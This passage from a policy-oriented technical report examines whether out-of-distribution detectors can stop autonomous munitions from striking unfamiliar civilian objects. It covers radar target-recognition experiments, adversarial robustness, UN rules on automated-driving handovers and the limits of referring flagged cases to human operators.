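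The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the scores. No real detector could do this, since it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups, and its error was still more than 5% with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images. The actual detectors did considerably worse, largely because they gave weight to features irrelevant to the difference. Choosing the right features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 AUROC on average, but features chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

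Adding a class for "other" objects did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In a test on CIFAR-10, training on outliers also lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. A munition trained this way could recognise fewer harvesters as new in some tests and also misread more lorries in bad weather.

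Later results counter part of this criticism. Lee and colleagues found that a recognition model's earlier layers can hold useful information that its last layers discard. For the model trained on everyday photographs, PLUM's AUROC was 0.65 with features from the last hidden layer but 0.93 with features from before the layers built only for the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' test with the correct names suggests the same for models trained on captions. So the criticism applies most strongly to a small network trained only on the munition's target types and monitored through its final layer.

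### Runway images in fog and noise

The aircraft-landing study by Dario and colleagues compares the two goals on one task. On ordinary images, their OOD monitor, which checks the image itself, and their error monitor, which checks the network's internal activity, caught almost the same number of errors. But the error monitor raised fewer false alarms. Images that it rejected but the model had handled correctly made up 6.6% of all images, compared with 15.0% for the OOD monitor.

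They then damaged the 2,212 test images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness at three strengths. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of all images. "Lost" means the monitor rejected an image that the model got right.

| Damage | Model wrong | OOD monitor: caught | OOD monitor: lost | Error monitor: caught | Error monitor: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
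| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

In heavy noise, the model was wrong four times out of five and the error monitor caught hardly any of the mistakes. Dario and colleagues explain that noise that disrupts the model can also disrupt a monitor that depends on the model's internal activity. The OOD monitor correctly rejected every image. This is the best evidence in favour of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a simple check on the image kept working when the more sophisticated error monitor failed.

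However, the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image with light noise, effectively switching the system off, even though the model still got about two-thirds of those images right. It caught few of the model's errors on images with light or medium frosted blur, which apparently left brightness and edges within the normal range. With heavy frosted blur, it caught about 70% of the errors.

Dario and colleagues recommend using the monitors in sequence, with the OOD monitor rejecting plainly abnormal images before the error monitor checks the rest. They accept high losses of good images in fog or noise because such conditions are rare in their setting, but conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Smoke and dust are common on a battlefield, so a munition would incur these losses more often. Every test image contained a runway, so the study does not measure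 how either monitor would respond to an unknown kind of object.

### Using two scores together

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, treat detecting unfamiliar images and catching wrong labels as complementary goals. Their system gives each image one score for familiarity and another for how likely its label is to be correct, and accepts the label only if both scores pass their thresholds.

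The ImageNet tests measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over strict and loose settings, and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as wrong. With softmax confidence alone, the average was 24.1% for near-OOD images and 9.8% for far-OOD images. Adding a Mahalanobis score lowered these figures to 22.6% and 7.7%. The second score cut the average by about a fifth for far-OOD images but only about a sixteenth for near-OOD images, the group a harvester would probably belong to.

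Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, because Li and colleagues chose the best pair of thresholds after seeing the test results, and one threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. In a more realistic experiment, they chose the thresholds in advance on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs, then tested on CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. The F1 score, which is high only if the system accepts most of the familiar images with correct labels and little else, was 0.244 for confidence alone, 0.249 for the familiarity score alone, and 0.260 for both.

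The combination still helped, but only slightly. Thresholds chosen on the test images themselves would have given 0.319. Most of the possible benefit was lost because the unfamiliar images in the test differed from those used to set the thresholds. Engineers who set the munition's thresholds on pictures of buses can expect a similar loss when it flies over harvesters.

### When detection can be learned at all

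In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether better methods could ever remove these failures. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate for every kind of unfamiliar input the problem allows. They proved that no procedure can do this without limits on what the unfamiliar inputs may be.

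The simplest obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar objects can look the same to a sensor. Suppose that a carrier and a harvester can produce identical thermal images from far away. In one valley, nine out of ten such images show carriers, and in another, nine out of ten show harvesters. A detector that accepts these images as familiar is wrong about one in ten in the first valley and nine in ten in the second. A detector that flags them has the opposite error rates. The training data contain only carriers and are the same for both valleys, so they can't show which detector to use, even if more images of carriers are added.

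Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar objects can be impossible even if they never look identical to familiar ones. Their proof covers detectors of limited flexibility when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Such a detector has to accept some images that were not in the training data, or it would reject every new picture of a tank. It therefore accepts a whole region around the training images, and no one can tell from the training data whether that region also contains images of unfamiliar objects.

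The theorem leaves several ways out, each of which adds an assumption:

- There are only finitely many possible inputs, and the detector is flexible enough to memorise them. It can then flag everything that never appeared in training. Digital images do meet the first condition, but even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so no training set could come close to covering them.
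- There are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, and for each of them a single detector is close to the best against every kind of unfamiliar input that might occur with it.
- The inputs are spread out within known limits, so that unfamiliar ones cannot all be concentrated in a tiny region, and some detector that the engineers could train makes no mistakes.

These are assumptions about the place where the weapon will fly, and no one can confirm them from familiar training images. A commander could check them with some confidence only where someone had already listed and photographed the local machines. Engineers could then add those photographs to the training data.

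## Radar target recognition with vehicles the model never saw

A weapon has to identify a vehicle's type from above, often from a small, noisy image. This is a narrower task than sorting photographs of fish, zebras and house numbers. Engineers in automatic target recognition have worked on it for decades, mostly with radar, and their experiments are the closest public evidence on this task. In some of them, researchers leave certain vehicle types out of the training data and check whether a detector flags them.

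### Ten vehicles in a grass field

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses as it flies past a scene, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud. The image records how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by grainy noise called speckle. The pattern changes with the vehicle's heading and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down.

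Most of the research uses MSTAR, a dataset that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It contains radar images of two tanks, two armoured carriers, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, an army lorry and a bulldozer. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the resolution as 0.3 metres, so a 6-metre vehicle is only about 20 resolution cells long. In the standard test, researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that deep networks now identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

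SAMPLE, a newer and smaller dataset, pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles in the same positions, all from a 70-degree range of headings. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so developers want to train on simulated ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that SAMPLE's creators used detailed records of the real scenes to make the simulated images as close as possible to the real ones. A developer working from a few photographs of an enemy vehicle would probably produce less realistic images.

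### Detecting the vehicles left out

Radar engineers call a vehicle that resembles a target a confuser, and an "out-of-library" confuser is one the system has no model of. Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, tested a system on such vehicles before deep learning became dominant in the field. When they set it to detect 90% of targets, its false alarm rate on out-of-library confusers was 50%. Adding models of other confusers and a statistical model of the system's scores reduced that rate to 35%.

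Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, ran a more recent version of this test at the Air Force Research Laboratory. He first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR vehicles. He then trained a small classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR types, using at most 25 labelled images of each, and used the other three types as the unfamiliar vehicles. He repeated the test with different random choices of types and averaged the results.

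The detector used softmax confidence with a high temperature. Inkawhich tested it with ordinary training and with outlier exposure, using the ship-dominated collection as outliers. The table gives the AUROC with 25 images per type.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles (real) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Other vehicles on grass (simulated) | 0.53 | 0.87 |
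| Other vehicles on roads (simulated) | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |

Outlier exposure made noise and digits easy to detect but barely helped with real vehicles of a new type. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 would miss about 60% of the new vehicles at a false alarm rate of 5%. With only one training image per type, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was 0.56, close to chance. This matters because a military may have very few radar images of a newly fielded enemy vehicle.

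Inkawhich also found that detecting new vehicles conflicts with recognising known ones under new conditions. Known vehicles viewed at 30 degrees got scores about as low as those of held-out vehicles, so a threshold strict enough to flag the new types would also reject most of the known ones at that angle. A munition flying at 500 metres views a tank at 15 degrees from about 1.9 kilometres away and at 30 degrees from about 870 metres, so it could accept the tank at first and then flag it as unfamiliar as it got closer.

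### Swapping the known and unknown vehicles

An average over random choices can hide large differences between them. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) reported results for five random choices separately. They trained each network on a quarter of the available MSTAR images of the known types and computed the Mahalanobis distance from the network's features. For each known type, they set a threshold in advance at the most extreme value in the training data.

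| Vehicles left out of training | AUROC | FPR95 | Share flagged at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer, two tanks, lorry, anti-aircraft gun | 0.91 | 32% | 80% |
| Howitzer, fighting vehicle, scout car, two carriers | 0.45 | 94% | 9% |
| Fighting vehicle, one carrier, bulldozer, lorry, anti-aircraft gun | 0.72 | 85% | 40% |
| Howitzer, fighting vehicle, one carrier | 0.46 | 91% | 1% |
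| All except the howitzer, fighting vehicle and scout car | 0.92 | 38% | 22% |

The first two rows use the same ten vehicles but swap which group the network was trained on and which it never saw. A manufacturer could report an AUROC of 0.91 from the first row, while a reviewer who swapped the groups would find the detector slightly worse than chance. Two other detectors also got worse after the swap, but by less. Feature collapse may be part of the reason, since the network in the second row was trained without carriers.

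The last row has the highest AUROC in the table, yet the preset threshold flagged only 22% of the unknown vehicles. Lee and Kim argue that the right threshold depends on which unknown vehicles turn up, and that nobody can keep recalibrating it on a battlefield. The right threshold also changed with the amount of training data. In the split from the first row, the preset threshold flagged only 9% of unknown vehicles when the network was trained on all 1,784 images. With 90 training images, it flagged every unknown vehicle, but also more than 99% of the known ones.

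Lee and Kim's own method uses the differences between an image's features and those of training images from each known type. It raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.87 in the fourth row but only from 0.45 to 0.63 in the second, and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.87 in the first. A state that wanted to rely on such a detector could ask the manufacturer to test it with many choices of held-out vehicles and report the worst result as well as the average.

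### Networks trained on simulated radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether networks are more likely to mislabel images that a detector flags as unfamiliar. The team came from a US Navy research centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate and a contractor. They trained 50 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on 806 simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added. They examined four of the networks with a nearest-neighbour detector set to flag 1% of familiar images.

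| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar depression angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Not applicable |
| Random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector flagged a larger share of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, even though the networks labelled the clean ones more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection cannot replace measuring accuracy.

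The alarms were still somewhat informative on the real images at familiar angles. The best of the four networks labelled 92% of accepted images correctly, compared with 78% of flagged ones. The detector flagged 96 of that network's 172 errors, but it also flagged 336 images that the network had labelled correctly. The accuracy on real images is probably slightly too high, because the team had used some of them to choose the amount of training noise.

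Accuracy also varied greatly among the 50 networks, from 11% to 96% on the real images at 30 degrees, although that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. A developer who retrained a munition's network on the same images could not assume that the old test results still applied. Every vehicle in these radar tests was of a type the networks had learned, so the study does not measure how well the detector finds new types.

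### Recognising the ground instead of the tank

The high scores on MSTAR may depend partly on the ground around the vehicles. Shaya blanked out a large square at the centre of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had noticed as early as 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images have the same background clutter.

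Shaya tested classifiers, not OOD detectors, but the result also casts doubt on the held-out experiments. If each vehicle type appears on its own patch of ground, a detector could flag a held-out tank because of the grass around it. The detector would then score higher on MSTAR but be useless at another site, where unfamiliar grass would surround every vehicle, familiar or not.

The public release of ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset, has 97,375 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, it was 97% accurate on new images from those scenes but only 23% accurate on the three cluttered ones. Hiding the background during both training and testing raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 31%, so the network's reliance on the background had caused some of its errors. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images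 did not solve the problem and relied on the background even more.

Viewing angle also affected accuracy. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya then trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but on images of the other ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and labelled 90% of their images as one of the 30 types. Its accuracy on the 30 types was 69%, so an operator who mostly encountered those would have little reason to suspect that it performed so poorly on the other ten.

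Shaya suggests a remedy that needs no OOD detector. The aircraft already records its viewing angle, so software can compare this with the angles in the training data for each vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Engineers could verify such a rule as easily as an altitude limit. It would help prevent errors when known vehicles are viewed from unfamiliar angles, but it wouldn't work for a harvester that is missing from the training data, because there would be no recorded angles to compare.

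### Farms, wrecks and other sensors

The vehicle in MSTAR closest to a combine harvester is the bulldozer. The held-out experiments do not include tractors, buses or ambulances, which matter most for the law on distinction. They also omit burnt-out wrecks and vehicles under netting or parked against a barn. The datasets barely cover even small modifications, since MSTAR has several variants of only two vehicle types and SAMPLE has none. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, criticises MSTAR for its "ideal collection conditions" and narrow range of depression angles.

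*SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, extends the tests by adding the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE and defining experiments with out-of-library confusers. This helps, but the extra images are still from MSTAR.

If a model were trained on MSTAR's military vehicles and its detector tested on ATRNet-STAR's civilian ones, a high score would prove little about whether the detector can recognize unfamiliar vehicles. Images from a different radar over different ground would look unusual whatever they showed. A fair test would need one sensor to record both groups of vehicles in the same fields, at the same angles and in the same season.

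Thermal images are closer to what a small munition's camera would record. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, a joint project of Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) tested a method for rejecting unknown classes on DSIAC, a military image collection that includes infrared pictures. They report that it outperformed many earlier methods, but Lee and Kim's swapped groups suggest that the result may depend on which vehicles the researchers left out.

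### Inputs altered to deceive the detector

In all these tests, nobody is trying to fool the detector. An enemy might try to make a tank seem unfamiliar so that the munition aborts, or a decoy seem familiar so that the munition is wasted on it. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both kinds of deception on ordinary photographs, using alterations too small to change what a person would recognise in them. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

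| Detector | No alteration | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, an earlier defence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, the paper's defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The first two detectors used a vision transformer and were almost perfect on unaltered images, but they fell to chance or far below it when images were altered to deceive them. ATD, which is trained partly on altered images, avoided much of this loss but did somewhat worse on unaltered images. It was less effective on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, its AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.553 when both groups of images were altered.

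Results also depend on whether the deception targets the classifier or the detector. For another defence, OSAD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 against alterations aimed at the classifier, but 0.544 against alterations aimed at the detector. *TriScore* (2026) reports that its detector's AUROC was at least 0.62 on every network tested, but the alterations in that test targeted the classifier. An enemy who knew about the detector might lower the AUROC further.

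Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested their defence against image alterations designed to raise or lower the detector's score. They found that some earlier detectors resist one kind of alteration but not the other. Their method scores many slightly noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and treats unstable scores as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. It improved on earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points, though a gain that large can start from a detector that performed worse than chance. Adding more noise made the detector harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images.

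These experiments change pixels directly, which is easier than altering a real vehicle, but an enemy in the field can also make changes large enough for a person to notice. A miss rate measured on undisguised vehicles could greatly understate the miss rate against opponents who have had time to study the weapon.

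## Handing control back to a person

A detector's alarm is useful only if the person who receives it makes the right decision. Asking a person assumes that they can answer in time and will judge the object better than the weapon did. Regulators have relied on a similar assumption for self-driving cars since 2021, and the rules for those cars are far more detailed than the public rules for weapons.

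### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. According to United Nations treaty records, it entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, which do not include the United States or China. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version, since amended, allows up to 130 km/h.

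A driver can switch the system on only on a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must also be belted in and available to take over, the system and its data recorder must be working, and the environment must allow the system to operate. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a "transition demand" at once, telling the driver to take over.

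Suppose a car at 130 km/h runs into heavy rain and the driver does not react:

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Displays hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, turns off films and games on its screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
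| About 19 s | Comes to a stop, if it began braking after 10 s |

The car must stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds, then another 163 metres while braking to a stop. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres ahead so that it can stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

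The handover gives the driver time to deal with worsening conditions, but it is too slow for an object lying in the lane. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 4 seconds at that speed. The car itself therefore has to brake or steer around the object, and the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

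### Which triggers would need an OOD detector

Most of the regulation's triggers are conditions that engineers can list and test in advance:

| Trigger | Means of detection | Need for an OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or belt undone | Seat and buckle sensors | None |
| End of the permitted road | Map and satellite receiver | None |
| Failed sensor | Self-check | None |
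| Rain or fog that shortens the detection range | Comparison with the range the manufacturer declared | Little, if the check covers that kind of weather |
| Missing lane markings | Camera and recognition software | Some, because the software may find lines that are not there |
| Roadworks, or an approaching emergency vehicle | Recognition software trained on examples | Some, for unusual layouts and vehicles |
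| A scene unlike anything in the training data | OOD detector | Complete |

The last row is not in the regulation. The regulation defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", so the definition covers only events that someone has already thought of. Its examples include roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry. The car must also recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand over control, which could include unfamiliar scenes, but the manufacturer declares which types of situation will trigger a demand.

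The regulation comes closest to addressing unfamiliar inputs in a clause on perception, under which a single perception malfunction "without failure", meaning that no component has broken, should not cause a hazardous event. This seems to cover a case where the camera works but the software misreads an unfamiliar trailer. The manufacturer must describe its safeguards and show that they are safe, but it does not have to install a detector for unfamiliar inputs or report a miss rate.

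A car can often manage without identifying an unfamiliar object, because it should avoid hitting anything solid that its radar or laser scanner detects in the lane, whether a sofa or a cow. A munition has to identify the object because it is deciding whether to hit it. A law for weapons could therefore copy the regulation's timetable and still lack the most important trigger for a weapon, which is the detection of an unfamiliar object.

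### The next UN regulation

In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved broader rules for fully automated driving, which it expected to enter into force in about a month. But in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave states six months to object to the draft, Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

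The draft UN rules on automated driving also cover cars that hand control back to a driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers would have to prove that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a "safety case" of claims, arguments and evidence. Reports from the negotiations, carried in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe the draft as relying more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

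This approach could give OOD detectors a role, since a manufacturer could present their measured miss rates as evidence. But regulators would audit whether the manufacturer had covered reasonably foreseeable conditions, and unfamiliar inputs include some that nobody foresaw. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a parallel set of global rules would have manufacturers describe the design domain by geography, road type, weather, lighting and other road users. The harvester over farmland passed checks of that kind.

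China has published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also requires a minimum risk manoeuvre when the person responsible for taking over fails to do so.

### How quickly people respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning included sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Conditions with a longer average also had more variation between drivers, so a designer who allows only the average time will leave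 many people without enough.

Takeover time measures how long a driver takes to begin acting, not whether the action is right. Braking is a sensible first reaction to most surprises on a road, so a driver can brake before understanding the problem. A weapon operator can likewise press an abort button before understanding the problem, but has to identify the object before approving an attack.

During a missile's final approach, even a quick human reaction takes up most of the remaining time. In the earlier example, a missile 1,000 metres from the harvester had 4 seconds left and could shift its point of impact by 240 metres. If an operator takes 2.7 seconds to press abort, the missile has 1.3 seconds left and can shift by about 25 metres. If the radio link adds a second of delay, the shift is little more than a metre. Asking a person is therefore useful only before the final approach, such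 as while a munition is still circling.

### Whether the person knows better

Referral can work well in medicine. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) tested a system that classifies X-ray examinations when its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. They used past examinations from the German screening programme. The table gives the results from sites whose images they had not used in training, covering about 83,000 examinations with roughly 2,800 cancers.

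| Who decided | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model, with uncertain cases referred | 89.8% | 94.4% |

In this configuration, the model decided 63% of the examinations by itself. It was worse than a radiologist overall but better on the examinations it was sure about, so the two together outperformed either alone. The gain came from letting the model decide the easier cases, which was safe because it referred the rest to a radiologist.

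The munition differs from this system in several ways. Radiologists have good-quality images, and a doubtful result can lead to another examination. The test also used ordinary screening images, not a kind that the model had never encountered. Most importantly, the study was retrospective. For referred cases, it used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, when no model had flagged the cases as uncertain, and assumed that they would have made the same decisions after a referral.

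*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption. The task was to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A group of models handled the clear photographs and deferred on the rest, about 1% of the total. In past records, individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of all photographs.

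The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half. For each photograph, a participant received one of four messages. The accuracy figures were:

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Prediction given, with or without the deferral | 57.8% |
| Prediction withheld, with or without the deferral | 60.2% |

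(The last two rows are averages over two messages each.) Volunteers were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred to them, perhaps because they concentrated harder on a photograph they expected to be difficult. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate. Even the best result was only 12 points above guessing, far below the volunteers' usual accuracy, because the model had handed over photographs that people also found hard.

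People and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified. When they were shown a wrong prediction with no mention of a deferral, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is below chance. They also followed the model more often when they were less sure of their own answer.

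An operator asked about the harvester might therefore do better without seeing the label "armoured carrier, 84%". The screen could show the image with a warning that the object may be unfamiliar. Bondi and colleagues caution that the effects of these messages may not carry over to other tasks or to experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, though their results differed in detail.

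Suppose operators were also right 62% of the time about the objects a munition refers to them. In the example with 50 unfamiliar objects, the monitor caught 30. If all 30 were civilian, operators would spare about 19 and approve attacks on the other 11. The safeguard would be much weaker than it appears from the detector's figures alone.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which withholding predictions likely to be harmful partly offset the damage that wrong advice did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the model had abstained missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

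For a weapon, the danger of this effect depends on the question the operator has to answer. An operator who wrongly answers no to "Is this a military vehicle?" spares a tank, but one who wrongly answers no to "Are there any civilians here?" could kill a farmer. Designers should therefore test the wording of a referral along with the detector.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

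People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, so the result does not predict how a drone crew would behave. But it gives armed forces a reason to check that a short course on AI has not made their operators too trusting.

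Frequent false alarms could lead operators to approve or reject attacks without judging each one. In the earlier calculation with 10 unfamiliar objects in 1,000, only about one alarm in ten was correct. An operator who has just approved attacks on 40 real tanks that the monitor flagged unnecessarily may approve an attack on the harvester out of habit. Another may stop trusting the weapon and reject every attack. In both cases the monitor would appear to be working, because it would still be sending alarms and receiving answers.

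Another difficulty is that the munition's operator usually has only the munition's own video, possibly compressed to fit the radio link, whereas a driver who takes over from a car can see the road directly through the windscreen. If smoke or distance has made the image hard for the model to interpret, it is likely to be hard for the operator too. Even the annotators who checked Fi-ImageNet-1k could not settle 38% of the doubtful photographs.

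A person can still add information that is not in the image. The operator may know that it is harvest season, that the field belongs to a working farm, or that no enemy unit is within 20 kilometres. A circling munition can also fly closer or film the object from another side. A useful referral would therefore give the operator the image that set off the alarm, a map, earlier frames and time for a second pass.

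### Several weapons and one operator

The time an operator needs also depends on how many other referrals are waiting. Suppose each munition sends a referral every 5 minutes on average, and the operator needs an average of 30 seconds to decide. Each munition then takes up a tenth of the operator's time. If referrals arrive at random and decision times vary randomly in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average time from referral to answer is

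$$T = \frac{s}{1 - N\lambda s}$$

where *s* is the average decision time, λ the rate of referrals per munition and *N* the number of munitions. The share of referrals still unanswered after a time *t* is

$$P(\text{no answer by } t) = e^{-t/T}$$

| Munitions | Average time to an answer | No answer within 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 s | 17% |
| 5 | 60 s | 37% |
| 8 | 150 s | 67% |
| 9 | 300 s | 82% |
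| 10 | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from eight munitions to nine adds only an eighth to the work but doubles the average time. An operator who dropped expired referrals would keep up somewhat better, but those referrals would still go unanswered.

Real referrals would probably come in bursts, which would make the delays worse. If smoke drifts across the area, every munition may flag its images at once. In the runway tests, light noise made the OOD monitor reject almost every image. If a force assigned nine munitions to each operator because an exercise had produced few referrals, referral could stop working the first time there was smoke.

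Regulation No. 157 requires the car to check, before any handover is necessary, that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. Weapons designers could similarly bar a munition from starting an attack run unless the radio link is working and an operator has confirmed within the last minute that they are free to answer.

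### When no answer comes

An enemy can also block the referral by jamming the radio, so that no person can tell the munition what to do about the harvester. The munition can keep circling and try the radio again, perhaps after climbing for a better signal. When the battery runs low, it must either attack or abort.

The designers settle that choice in advance. If the munition attacks only after an operator approves, no answer means abort. If it attacks unless an operator objects, no answer means attack. Let *q* be the chance of an answer in time and *c* the chance that the answer is right. A civilian harvester that the monitor has flagged is then attacked with probability

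$$q(1-c) \;\text{ if approval is required,} \qquad 1 - qc \;\text{ if silence counts as consent}$$

For a real tank that the monitor has flagged, the corresponding probabilities are *qc* and 1 − *q*(1 − *c*). The next table uses the 60-second limit from the queueing example and the illustrative accuracy of 62%.

| Situation | Harvester attacked, approval required | Harvester attacked, silence is consent | Tank attacked, approval required | Tank attacked, silence is consent |
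|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 munition per operator | 32% | 48% | 52% | 68% |
| 5 munitions | 24% | 61% | 39% | 76% |
| 9 munitions | 7% | 89% | 11% | 93% |
| Link jammed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

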